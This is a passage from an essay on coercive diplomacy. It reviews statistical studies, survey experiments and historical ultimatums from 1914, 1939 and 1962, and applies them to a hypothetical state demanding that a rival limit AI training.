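His objection matters less if the concern is escalation rather than bargaining power. Every refusal in his example leads to war, so the failure rate matters regardless of what the challenger gains on average. But a failure rate can't show what a smaller demand would have achieved. Both challengers in the example could have avoided war by asking for nine percentage points less.

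### Demands that threaten a target's survival

Haun comes closer to measuring the size of demands. He studied 116 crises between 1918 and 2003 in which a great power confronted a state too weak to threaten its survival. The great power made a compellent demand in 77 of them, and coercion worked in 43 of those (56%).

This success rate is higher than Sechser's partly because Haun counts some partial successes and some concessions that followed limited attacks. The choice of cases also affects the rate. Haun compared his 77 cases with 66 similar ones from Sechser's earlier doctoral research and found only 20 in common, and the two researchers disagreed about the outcome of four of those. A difference of a few percentage points between studies therefore means little.

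Haun sorts the great powers' main demands into four kinds: policy change, territory outside the target's homeland, homeland territory and regime change. When he controlled for other features of each crisis, the kind of demand had no clear effect on whether the great power achieved its aims, even though one would expect targets to resist the last two kinds most strongly.

The great power got the regime change it wanted in nine of ten cases, although Italy had to invade Albania to get it. Haun attributes this surprising success rate to selection. Six of the ten targets had no military means of resisting, and great powers that expected resistance often didn't rely on threats. Regime change was the aim in 13% of the compellent cases but in a third of the cases where the great power used brute force. Extreme demands can therefore have a good record because states make them mainly to targets that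 can't fight back, unlike a nuclear-armed AI power.

The consequences of giving in predict a target's response better than the kind of demand does. Haun predicts that a target will resist if it has the means and conceding would endanger its economy, its regime or its control of its people and homeland. This prediction was right in 51 of the 77 cases (66%). By a tally of his case list, coercion worked in just under a third of the cases where he predicted resistance and in about two-thirds of the rest.

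Haun also tested the idea that targets resist because they fear further demands. Its predictions were right in only 29 of 67 cases (43%), which seems to count against Goliath's Curse. But he assumes that a target has reason to fear further demands if the great power has already deployed enough forces to back them up. Those forces also make the current threat more believable, which could push a target to concede even if it did fear further demands. The test therefore probably can't separate the effect of that fear from the effect of a more believable threat.

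The survival result also warrants caution. In nine cases, Haun predicted success only because the target couldn't resist, and without those correct predictions his score would fall to 55%. He also had to judge after the fact whether a concession would have threatened the target's survival, and knowing that a target fought could easily make its survival seem to have been at stake.

If the result holds, it matters a good deal for AI arms control. A demand for incident reports wouldn't threaten a state's survival under any of Haun's criteria, but a demand to halt all large training might, if the target's government thought its economy or its defence against stronger rivals depended on AI.

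### Shows of force and room to compromise

The largest difference in Sechser's table is between threats made with a show of force, such as mobilising troops, which succeeded 50.0% of the time, and threats made without one, which succeeded 12.5% of the time. This would make sense if targets doubt words alone, because a bluffing state has less reason to pay for a mobilisation. Democracies did no better than other states, although their leaders supposedly risk more at home by backing down from a public threat.

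*The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* (Glick-Unterman, 2020), however, finds that beyond some point, costlier signals went with a lower chance that the target would give in. It catalogues American presidents' compellent threats and mobilisations since 1970, using more than 124,000 archival documents. Glick-Unterman's explanation is that presidents use the costliest signals late, after weaker ones have failed, and may by then be preparing for war or trying to justify it. Both findings could be right, because some military movement may help show that a threat is serious, while a very large build-up may be a sign that coercion has already failed.

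Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that American threats became less effective because war became less burdensome for the United States, so threatening it no longer showed much resolve. She finds that 55% of American compellent threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. Sechser's review of the book points out that these rates rest on 19 cases. Reclassifying three doubtful Cold War successes as failures lowers the Cold War rate to 27%, and the decline almost disappears.

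Firmness also seems to work better when a state leaves some room to compromise. In *Flexibility and Firmness in Crisis Bargaining*, Danilovic and Clare (2021) classified how the main parties bargained in international crises from 1918 to 2015. When both sides combined firmness with flexibility, they tended to reach a peaceful settlement in which neither simply gave in. Firmness alone brought no substantial advantage, and war was most likely when both sides relied on it.

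This finding is a reason to avoid maximal demands, which leave no room for a smaller settlement. A state could insist that its rival stop its largest training runs but negotiate over the size limit, the starting date and who inspects the data centres. However, the finding depends on both sides being flexible, and a state can't make its rival flexible in return.

It is hard to say how much of the peace was due to flexibility, because governments may compromise more readily when less is at stake, and such disputes would be less likely to end in war anyway. Danilovic and Clare also use the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which covers crises in general. Sechser could match only 117 of its 435 crises between 1918 and 2001 with a threat in his data. Danilovic and Clare's result is therefore more about how states behave in a crisis than about how they should phrase a demand.

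### What the White House noticed during the Berlin crisis

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) compares public and private threats using more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union was trying to force Western troops out of West Berlin. State Department papers record private Soviet and East German statements, an American monitoring service's translations cover the public ones, and White House documents show how American officials judged Soviet resolve. Katagiri and Min used these sources to trace week by week which signals changed officials' minds.

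Actions had more influence than statements. Private statements had more influence than public ones, contrary to the theory that a public threat is more believable because backing down from it is embarrassing. Katagiri and Min suggest that public statements are harder to interpret because they are so numerous and address several audiences at once. The monitoring service recorded over 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin alone. A private message can be aimed at one government, and the private statements were in fact more consistent.

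Private messages have only a limited advantage, since Katagiri and Min found that neither public nor private statements had much effect compared with actions. Governments can also misread actions. When the United States put its forces on alert worldwide during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, many Soviet leaders thought the alert was meant to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

The study covers one government's beliefs in one long crisis. It also measures whether officials believed the Soviets were resolved, not whether the officials were willing to give way. A private demand to halt AI training might convince a rival that the sender was serious, but the rival might still prefer confrontation to compliance.

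Private demands are probably underrepresented in Sechser's data. He found news reports from the time for more than 90% of his episodes. If some targets gave in to threats that never became public, the true success rate of compellent threats could be higher than 41.4%.

### Threats between great powers

The statistics are weakest on disputes between major powers, which matter most for AI. Sechser's 210 episodes contain 242 pairs of challenger and target, because a few episodes have several challengers. Only 20 of these pairs (8.3%) consist of two major powers. They include Japanese demands on the Soviet Union in the 1930s, Soviet demands on Britain and France during the 1956 Suez crisis, and American demands on the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962. In 85% of the pairs, the target was a minor power.

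Sechser doesn't report a separate success rate for the 20 pairs, and such a rate would be very uncertain. If eight had ended in full compliance, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 61%, which is too wide to show whether great powers give in to one another more or less often than smaller states do.

*Compelling with the Bomb?*, a January 2024 paper by Downes and Glaser, examines a small set of threats that mostly involved great powers. They argue that earlier studies tested the wrong thing, because a state with nuclear weapons doesn't necessarily threaten to use them. They found a nuclear signal in only six of 50 compellent threats by nuclear states in an expanded version of Sechser's data. The 18.2% success rate in Sechser's table therefore mostly reflects conventional threats by states that happened to have nuclear weapons.

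Using their own definition, which allows for wartime threats, Downes and Glaser count ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded:

| Threat | What the target was to do |
| --- | --- |
| United States to Japan, 1945 | Surrender unconditionally |
| United States to the Soviet Union, 1962 | Remove its missiles from Cuba |
| Soviet Union to China, 1969 (the second of two threats) | Return to talks about their border |

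Success wasn't simply related to the size of the demand. One successful threat required China only to negotiate, while another required Japan to surrender. Japan was already losing a war, though, and the United States had just destroyed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union failed to get Western forces out of West Berlin in both 1958 and 1961.

Downes and Glaser distinguish two ways a nuclear threat can arise. In most cases, the target knows about its rival's weapons before the dispute begins. If it stays in the dispute anyway, it has probably decided that the issue is worth the risk, so the outcome depends less on the size of the rival's arsenal than on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. In the remaining cases, the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan. The target then has to reconsider its position, and a large advantage in weapons can make it give way.

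A dispute over AI training would probably be of the first kind, because both governments would know roughly what the other could do and would have had time to decide how much to risk. It might become more like the second if one government revealed an unexpected capability, such as a system that could disable the other's air defences. That could make the other government more willing to concede, but also more determined to catch up.

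All these figures come from disputes in which one side threatened or used force, or from crises where war was a real possibility. They provide little guidance on an ordinary diplomatic request, such as a proposal that two governments report AI incidents to each other. A state that refused would risk much less than the targets in Sechser's data did, and a state that agreed would have less reason to worry about looking weak.

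## What experiments show about how demands are received

Governments choose which demands to make, so researchers can't easily use the historical record to separate the effect of a demand's framing from the effect of the dispute behind it. Experimenters can separate the two by giving randomly chosen groups versions of a story that differ in one detail. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, that detail is probably the reason.

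### Whether people believe a promise of restraint

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro used this method to study how power and past behaviour affect assurances. In March 2018, they asked 1,028 American adults to imagine advising a fictional president during a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. It threatens "more active measures" if Washington refuses, which the president's experts take to mean harassing American patrols. China also says it looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over.

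Every participant read the same demand, threat and promise, but two other details varied at random. The first was whether the experts said China or the United States had military superiority in the area. The second was whether they said China had kept to a 2020 agreement to divide another island chain with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it.

Participants then rated how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to challenge American forces later even if the United States gave in. They also chose a response, from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died. The table shows how much each detail changed the average answer.

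| Answer | Effect of Chinese military superiority | Effect of keeping the deal with Vietnam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in the threat (0 to 4) | +0.40 | No clear effect |
| Belief in the assurance (0 to 4) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (0 to 3) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the promise less so, which fits Pauly's argument that strengthening one weakens the other. The effect on the threat was larger, so participants were on balance more willing to give in to a stronger China. This seems to conflict with Sechser's finding that stronger challengers succeed less often. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical participant thought China was only "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat much more believable. If a threat is already believable, extra power might mainly make the promise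 less believable.

It is hard to say which situation an AI dispute would resemble. A nuclear-armed rival would believe that the other side could destroy a data centre, but might well doubt that it would risk nuclear war to do so. Greater military strength wouldn't necessarily remove that doubt.

China's record with Vietnam had a clear but modest effect. On the five-point scale, average belief in the assurance was 1.72 if China had pressed Vietnam for more and 2.06 if it had kept the deal. The midpoint of 2 means "as likely as not", so keeping the deal only turned mild distrust into roughly even odds. Cebul and colleagues estimate that keeping the deal made participants about 13% less willing to resist. It didn't make the threat any less believable, which suggests that a state can seem both restrained and determined.

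All participants in the experiment read the same promise, but how much they believed it depended on how China had treated a different country in the preceding five years. Careful wording may therefore not be enough to make a promise about AI believable, and a state may have to start building its record well before it makes a demand. The experiment didn't compare different promises, however, so a more specific promise, or one that came with inspections, might have been more believable than a vague hope for peaceful relations.

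The two versions of the Vietnam story differ in how aggressive China is, as well as in whether it kept its word, so participants may have been reacting to the aggression in China's pressure on Vietnam. The political scientist Makito Takei separated broken commitments from aggression in an experiment with 1,515 American adults in May 2024. Participants read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also learned that this could count as breaking the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

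For China, this information reduced the share of participants who said they were likely to believe its future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the fall was only 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Breaking a promise therefore reduces a government's credibility even when the behaviour is the same, and the loss seems to be greater for rivals than for friends. But the information had no clear effect on participants' willingness to work with either government. A state with a poor record might still be able to start talks with a rival about AI, although its promises would be less likely to be believed.

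### When force makes the target more determined

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor made Americans far more willing to fight, whereas a threat is supposed to make resistance look worse than giving in. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested whether smaller incidents can also make people more willing to fight. In February 2016, they surveyed 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All participants read about a tense dispute with China over American military access to the East China Sea, and four of the five randomly assigned groups also read about an incident.

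| What participants read | Support for using force to assert the American claim |
| --- | --- |
| No incident | 40% |
| China deliberately shoots down an American plane, and the pilot dies | 64% |
| A Chinese plane makes dangerous passes and almost hits an American one | 46% |
| The same passes end in a collision, and the American pilot dies | 58% |
| An American plane crashes in a storm, and the pilot dies | No clear change from 40% |

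The attack also raised the share of participants who would accept at least a low risk of war with China from 42% to 58%, but the share who would stand firm whatever the risk rose only from 3% to 6%.

One possible explanation is that an attack reveals something about the attacker. Participants did see China as more aggressive after the shooting, and a harder line against a more aggressive rival might be sensible. The collision and near-miss scenarios were designed to rule this out, since China behaves the same way in both and only luck differs. Participants in those two groups had similar views of China's strength and intentions, but support for force was still 12 points higher after the collision.

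Dafoe and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to concerns about honour and reputation. Participants who read about the attack or the collision gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, and less to the danger of war. The loss of a life can't be the whole explanation, because the pilot's death in the storm had no such effect.

The experiment varied what China did, not what it asked for, so it provides limited evidence about demands. The near miss is the closest of the five cases to a threat, because it involves danger but no harm. Support for force was six points higher in the near-miss group than among participants who read about no incident, but with about 350 people per group, that gap could be due to chance. The results are therefore much better evidence about coercion that kills someone than about stern language. They also needn't conflict with Sechser's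 finding that threats succeed more often when they come with a show of force, since a state can mobilise troops without killing anyone.

The experiment included no case like a state sabotaging a rival's data centre to back up its demand for a halt to AI training. Such sabotage would be deliberate, like the shooting, but might injure nobody, like the near miss. The rival's public also couldn't react to it if their government hid it or mistook it for a technical fault. But if engineers died and the cause became public, the rival's government might find it much harder to accept even terms it had been considering.

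Words alone may also provoke some resistance. Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman argue in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2023) that people resist threats partly because of reactance, an urge to reassert their freedom when someone tries to take away a choice. If they are right, a demand that lets the target decide how to comply might meet less resistance than one that dictates every step. For example, a state could ask its rival to keep training below an agreed limit and let the rival decide which projects to cut.

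### Precise, public and justified threats

Danielle Lupton studied the wording of threats more directly in an experiment published in *Security Studies* in 2024. She used a conjoint design, in which participants judge cases whose features all vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. The features included how specific and severe the threat was, whether the leader made it in public or private, and how the leader justified it.

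Participants found precise threats more credible than vague ones. They found threats less credible when the leader appealed to reputation, as a president might by saying the country had to show it keeps its word. Whether the threat was public or private made little or no difference. The severity of the event that set off the crisis also affected how credible participants found the response.

If this carries over to AI, "we will stop all chip exports to you on 1 March" should be more believable than "there will be consequences". A government might also do better to explain what it fears from its rival's AI work than to say that its own credibility is at stake. But Lupton measured only whether people believed a threat, not whether they would give in to it. A precise threat may also be harder to back away from, and a rival that believed the export threat might stockpile chips before 1 March.

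Takei ran a separate conjoint experiment, also published in 2024, with 1,203 American participants. Both public and private threats made participants think a country was more likely to stand firm, and public threats had a slightly larger effect. Katagiri and Min's study of the Berlin crisis suggested that private threats had the larger effect.

The difference may arise because survey participants read a single clear statement, while American officials faced many during the Berlin crisis. An AI demand would probably be received in conditions more like Berlin, because ministers, legislators and company executives on both sides talk about AI constantly, and either side could easily be unsure which of the other's public remarks to take seriously.

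### The same proposal from a friend or a rival

In the 1980s, the psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross and their colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. They changed only the name of whoever had supposedly proposed it:

| Supposed source | Share who thought the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States |
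| --- | --- |
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Stillinger and Ross used the term reactive devaluation for people's tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Compared with attributing the plan to unnamed analysts, attributing it to Reagan raised its rating by only 10 points, while attributing it to Gorbachev lowered it by 36. Most of the gap therefore came from distrust of the rival rather than loyalty to the president.

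In *Reactive Devaluation of an “Israeli” vs. “Palestinian” Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found that Israeli participants rated a real Israeli government proposal lower if they thought that the Palestinians had written it. Hawkish Israelis, but not doves, also thought a proposal was relatively bad for their own side when they believed that a dovish Israeli government had made it.

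Maoz and colleagues also explored whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who makes it. This could happen with many terms in an AI agreement. Suppose a draft said that both sides would "suspend large training runs until inspections are in place". Officials might read this as a short pause if their own government had written it, but if a rival had written it, they might suspect that the rival would drag out the inspections while improving its existing models.

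Discounting a rival's proposal can be rational. A government seldom proposes terms it expects to hurt its own interests, so if one side's gain is the other's loss, it helps to know who made the proposal. The pedestrians also had little other information to use, since few could have assessed the military effects of the cuts themselves. Government experts could examine the terms directly. But experts disagree about how much a given limit on AI would slow a country down, so even they might rely on the source more than they would for missiles.

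One remedy is for a third party to make the proposal. A proposal attributed to unnamed analysts was received nearly as well as one attributed to Reagan, which suggests that a plan from scientists or a neutral government might get a fairer hearing than the same plan from a rival. The advantage would shrink if the target learned that its rival had helped write the plan or paid the people who did.

A neutral author might not solve the whole problem, because people can also lose interest in a concession once it is offered. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses devaluation as an obstacle to settling disputes. Some of the supporting research studied Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its investments in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. The students tended to think less of whichever compromise they believed the university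 was about to adopt. A government that opened AI talks with its most generous terms might similarly find that its rival soon took them for granted and asked for more.

### High opening demands

None of the experiments above varied how much the sender asked for. Studies of first offers do vary this, but they usually concern money and involve no threat of force. They build on anchoring, the tendency for people's judgements to move towards a number they have just heard.

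Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler showed in *First Offers as Anchors* (2001) that negotiators who made the first offer in simulated sales tended to get a better price. A 2006 review of such experiments by Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the final one, which is strong by the standards of psychology. Galinsky and Mussweiler also found that the advantage of going first disappeared when the other side concentrated on its own target or on the first party's alternatives to a deal.

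Opening high can also end the negotiation. In *Starting High and Ending with Nothing* (2012), Martin Schweinsberg and colleagues found that extreme first offers offended recipients and made some of them walk away. Negotiators with little power were more likely to leave than those with a lot, although both groups took offence. This is somewhat surprising, since weaker negotiators usually have more to lose if talks fail. The result resembles Sechser's evidence that weak states often refuse demands from strong ones.

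Whether a high opening demand is worth the risk depends on what happens if the talks break down. Suppose a modest demand always leads to a settlement that gives the sender 50% of what it wants, while a higher one raises that to 60% but sometimes ends the talks. If the sender can still get 40% by other means after a breakdown, the higher demand gets it more on average as long as the talks fail less than half the time. If it would get nothing after a breakdown, the talks must fail less than about 17% of the time. A house seller whose buyer walks out can look for another buyer, but a state that drives its main AI rival out of the talks has nobody else to negotiate with.

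Anchoring might still be strong in talks about AI, because there is no accepted figure for a limit on training. If one side proposed a ceiling on computing power, later discussion could easily center on that number. However, governments would normally send delegations with targets of their own, and this kind of preparation protected negotiators from anchoring in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments. A sweeping opening demand, such as a halt to all training, also gives the other side no number to adjust, and may be more likely to convince it that there is nothing to discuss than to anchor the talks.

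### What citizens can tell us about leaders

Most participants in the survey experiments were ordinary Americans, whereas demands about AI would go to ministers, generals and heads of government. Cebul and colleagues review research suggesting that experienced decision-makers are more patient than the public, better at anticipating an opponent's moves and less inclined to gamble to avoid a loss. They expect these differences to change the size of the experimental effects but not their direction. Someone who looks further ahead should, if anything, worry more about what the challenger will demand next.

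In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix (Online)*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) reran their analysis on the 296 participants who were over 40 and had a college degree. In this group, a record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by 0.49 points, compared with 0.34 in the full sample, and lowered willingness to resist by 0.39 points, compared with 0.29. Chinese military superiority no longer clearly reduced resistance. This pattern would be expected if these participants thought harder about future demands, but the group is so small that the differences from the full sample could be due to chance. Its members are also rather poor proxies for foreign ministers.

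Studies that put the same questions to political elites and the public provide better evidence. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from the two groups and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently they make decisions. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and the British public, and found that handing nuclear launch decisions to an automated system makes a nuclear threat more believable in some circumstances. Their study examines AI as part of a threat, not as the object of a demand, but it shows that researchers can recruit serving politicians for experiments on coercion.

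Participants' nationality may matter more than their rank. Americans' responses to an imagined Chinese demand can help predict how Washington might respond to one, but an American demand for limits on AI would go to Beijing. Dafoe and colleagues ran one of their pilot studies in China and got similar results, which gives some support to their findings on provocation. But Chinese officials may not judge American promises the way American citizens judge Chinese ones, since each side remembers a different history of promises kept and broken.

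Surveys are better evidence of the pressure a leader would face at home than of how the leader would act, since leaders can sometimes resist that pressure. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot, much as in the most provocative version of the East China Sea experiment. American commanders wanted to strike back. President Kennedy recognised the danger of losing control of the crisis, held off and offered a deal that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted.

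An apology from the other side can make such restraint easier. Dafoe and colleagues list several incidents in which an apology seems to have reduced tension, including the 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. An apology would be harder to offer after a secret attack on a data centre, because the attacker would first have to admit what it had done.

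## Four ultimatums and what followed

Historians can use the notes, cables and minutes that governments wrote at the time to learn what leaders did when a threat was real. These records are unusually full for four crises, in 1914, 1939, 1962 and 1991, in which a powerful state made a specific demand and had forces ready to back it up.

These four cases illustrate how a demand can lead to war or to a settlement, but they can't establish how often either happens, partly because they are famous for having been dangerous. War began or widened in three of them, whereas Fey and Kenkel found that war followed only 13% of crises with an ultimatum. Two of the four are ultimatums only in a loose sense, because Moscow set Finland no deadline and Robert Kennedy insisted in 1962 that he was not delivering one.

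| | Austria-Hungary to Serbia, 1914 | Soviet Union to Finland, 1939 | United States to Soviet Union, 1962 | Coalition to Iraq, 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | Suppress anti-Austrian groups, with Austrian officials taking part | A naval base, islands and border territory | Remove the missiles from Cuba | Leave Kuwait within seven days |
| Time to answer | 48 hours | No fixed limit | About a day, after five days of public crisis | About a day |
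| Delivery | Formal note, with copies to other powers | Private talks, then a public speech | Public speech and blockade, then a private message | Public statement |
| Promise | None | A larger area of land elsewhere | No invasion of Cuba and, secretly, no missiles in Turkey | No attack on retreating troops |
| Answer | Yes to most points, often with conditions | Part of what Moscow wanted | Yes | Yes to leaving, but in 21 days and with conditions |
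| Result | War | War | Settlement | Ground war |

### A note written for refusal

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb in Sarajevo shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and on the evening of 23 July its minister in Belgrade delivered a note that gave the Serbian government 48 hours to reply. Milestone Documents' *Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia and the Serbian Reply* (1914) contains both the note and the reply.

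Serbia had to publish a declaration condemning anti-Austrian propaganda and meet ten numbered demands. Some were humiliating but fairly clear, such as dissolving a nationalist society and punishing border officials who had helped the assassins. Others were more open-ended, requiring Serbia to dismiss officers whom Vienna would name later, accept Austrian help in suppressing the movement against the empire, and let Austrian delegates take part in the murder investigation. Vienna promised nothing in return, not even to consider the matter closed.

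Serbia replied about fifteen minutes before the deadline, having ordered its army to mobilise that afternoon. It flatly refused only the Austrian role in the investigation, which it said would violate its constitution. It claimed not to understand what other help Vienna wanted to provide on Serbian soil, but offered to accept whatever international law allowed. Many of its other concessions had conditions, such as dismissing officers only if a judicial inquiry proved them guilty. If Vienna was still dissatisfied, Serbia was willing to refer the dispute to the international tribunal at The Hague or to the great powers.

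Opinions differ on how much Serbia conceded. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, Austria-Hungary's main ally, thought when he read the reply that it removed every reason for war. The historian Christopher Clark argues in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) that it was a politely worded rejection of most of the demands. The conditions in the reply give Clark's reading some support, but they probably made little difference to what happened next. The Serbian prime minister, Nikola Pashitch (1914), told his legations abroad that the Austrian minister had said he would compare the reply with his instructions. When Pashitch returned to his ministry, he learned that the Austrian minister had already rejected the reply and was leaving Belgrade that evening. Austria-Hungary declared war three days later.

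There is more direct evidence that Vienna wanted a refusal. According to the minutes of a council of ministers on 7 July, everyone except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, thought a purely diplomatic success would be worthless. They wanted demands so far-reaching that Serbia would almost certainly refuse, opening the way to war. *The ultimatum*, an article on a Habsburg history website, likewise concludes that Vienna tried to make its terms as unacceptable as possible. The short deadline also left other governments little time to mediate, and Vienna turned down a Russian request to extend it.

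Most of the Austrian ministers had already chosen war when they settled on the demand, so the crisis is weak evidence that large demands cause wars. It is better evidence of how a state might use a demand as a pretext. A government that wanted an excuse to strike a rival's data centres could insist that its own agents join police raids on AI companies, and give the rival 48 hours to reply. To outsiders, this might look much like a sincere but clumsy request for inspections.

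### Finland's reasons for refusing a trade

Stalin's demands on Finland were more open to bargaining. The border was only 32 kilometres from Leningrad, within range of long-range artillery, and he worried that a hostile power might attack the city through Finland. In a memorandum of 14 October 1939, the Soviet government (1939) asked for a 30-year lease on the port of Hanko, where it would build a naval base with up to 5,000 men. It also wanted several islands and some border territory, including part of the Karelian Isthmus north-west of Leningrad. In return for these 2,761 square kilometres, Finland would get 5,529 square kilometres of Soviet land further north. Both sides would dismantle their fortifications on the Isthmus.

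Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs was making Finland's case in *The Development of Finnish-Soviet Relations During the Autumn of 1939* (1940), but its account of the talks shows both sides making concessions. Moscow gave up its request for a mutual assistance pact, slightly reduced the planned garrison, and withdrew its demand about the fortifications. Finland offered most of the islands and then increased the area it would give up on the Isthmus. Weeks before the war, the American ambassador in Moscow, Laurence Steinhardt (1939), expected no great difficulty in reaching a settlement.

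The talks stalled in mid-November over the naval base and the new border. Finland had declared itself neutral and didn't want foreign troops on its mainland. Molotov (1939), the Soviet foreign minister, replied that the base would not be on Finnish territory if Finland sold or exchanged the land. This answered the legal objection but not the military one, since the Soviet troops would be in the same place. The border Moscow wanted would also have run close to Viipuri, Finland's largest export harbour.

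Finland's leaders also doubted that Moscow would keep a new agreement. The two countries already had a non-aggression treaty valid until 1945, and the Finnish foreign minister, Eljas Erkko, asked what would guarantee new treaties if Moscow ignored the old ones. In September, Moscow had assured the Baltic states that it would respect their neutrality, but within weeks it had induced them to accept Soviet bases. In Cebul and colleagues' experiment, participants judged a Chinese promise partly by how China had treated Vietnam, and Finland had similar reason to judge Moscow by how it had treated Estonia.

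The Soviet Union annexed all three Baltic states in 1940, which makes Finland's fears look reasonable in hindsight but doesn't prove that Finland would have suffered the same fate. The historian Stephen Kotkin, in his 2017 biography of Stalin, treats the talks as a serious attempt to get a deal. But soon after the invasion, Moscow recognised a puppet government for Finland under the communist Otto Kuusinen, so either Stalin's aims had grown or they had been larger all along. Finland refused partly because it feared further demands, but also because Erkko thought Moscow was bluffing. Finland's chief negotiator, J. K. Paasikivi, and its senior soldier, Marshal Mannerheim, favoured conceding more.

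Publicity made a compromise harder, although it didn't end the bargaining. Both governments had kept the terms confidential until 31 October, when Molotov described them in a speech to the Supreme Soviet. Finland's president, Kyösti Kallio, had worried that publicity would make the terms a matter of prestige for Moscow. After the speech, Moscow still proposed other sites for its base, and Finland presented its improved offer.

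On 26 November, the Soviet Union falsely accused Finnish troops of shelling its soldiers and demanded that Finland pull its forces back 20 to 25 kilometres. Finland proposed a joint investigation and talks about a withdrawal by both sides. Soviet forces invaded on 30 November. Finland held out for more than three months and then had to cede more territory than Moscow had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, according to *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. Stalin had expected an easy victory, and a more accurate estimate might have led him to accept one of Finland's offers.

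Moscow's offer of land didn't address Finland's main worry, whether it could defend itself after complying. A government that demanded a halt to AI training might make a similar mistake by offering money or trade. These could compensate the rival for lost business, but a rival that wanted AI for its defence would still feel less safe.

### The private bargain over Cuba

On 22 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He demanded the removal of the missiles and declared a naval "quarantine" to block further weapons. The blockade worked as a deterrent, since Soviet ships began to turn back, but it didn't remove the missiles already on the island. On 25 October, Roger Hilsman told the secretary of state in *Soviets Continue to Seek Abandonment of Quarantine While Missiles Stay* (1962) that Moscow was still trying to get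 the blockade lifted while keeping the missiles in Cuba.

Khrushchev then made two different offers. On 26 October, he privately suggested that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States pledged not to invade Cuba. The next day, he publicly asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey as well. Kennedy formally accepted the terms of the first offer and sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to discuss the rest with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

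Robert Kennedy and Anatoly Dobrynin each wrote an account of their meeting on the evening of 27 October. In both, Kennedy wanted an answer by the next day, repeated the offer not to invade Cuba, and said he wasn't giving an ultimatum. But the accounts differ in tone. In *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy wrote that he had told the ambassador that if Moscow didn't remove the bases, "we would remove them". *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) also reports the possibility of bombing, but includes Kennedy's fear that it would start a war in which millions of Americans and Russians would die. This makes the threat come across partly as a danger that the two governments shared.

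Robert Kennedy's and Dobrynin's accounts also differ on the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy wrote that there could be no deal "of any kind" over them. Dobrynin reported that the president was willing to remove them in four or five months as long as nobody mentioned it in public, because a public trade would damage the NATO alliance.

Dobrynin's version is more convincing. Robert Kennedy's own memorandum contains a line about settling the matter in four or five months, which someone later crossed out by hand. Dobrynin (1962) reports in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding three days after the meeting, on condition that nobody linked it to Cuba. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, admitted in 1989 that he had removed the explicit trade from it.

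It is less certain that the secret promise changed Khrushchev's mind. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives, concluded that he had decided to withdraw the missiles before he read Dobrynin's report. The public pledge not to invade Cuba and his fear of an imminent attack may have been enough to persuade him. The pledge also addressed a reason he gave for sending the missiles, which was to prevent another invasion like the failed one the United States had sponsored in 1961.

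In Kurizaki's model, a private demand spares the target's leader the embarrassment of giving in. In the Cuban missile crisis, secrecy mostly protected the leader who had made the demand. Khrushchev had to announce his withdrawal to the world on 28 October, while Kennedy could deny that he had traded anything for it. A government demanding limits on AI might similarly promise in private to relax some of its chip export controls a few months later. Chip companies would soon learn of the change, though, so the government could hide the connection between the two concessions more easily than its own concession.

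After Khrushchev agreed, the United States insisted that he also remove his bombers from Cuba, and he gave way in November. He may have found this demand easier to accept because it was small and closely related to the first. Kennedy then lifted the blockade, and the American missiles were gone from Turkey by the following spring.

### Seven days or twenty-one

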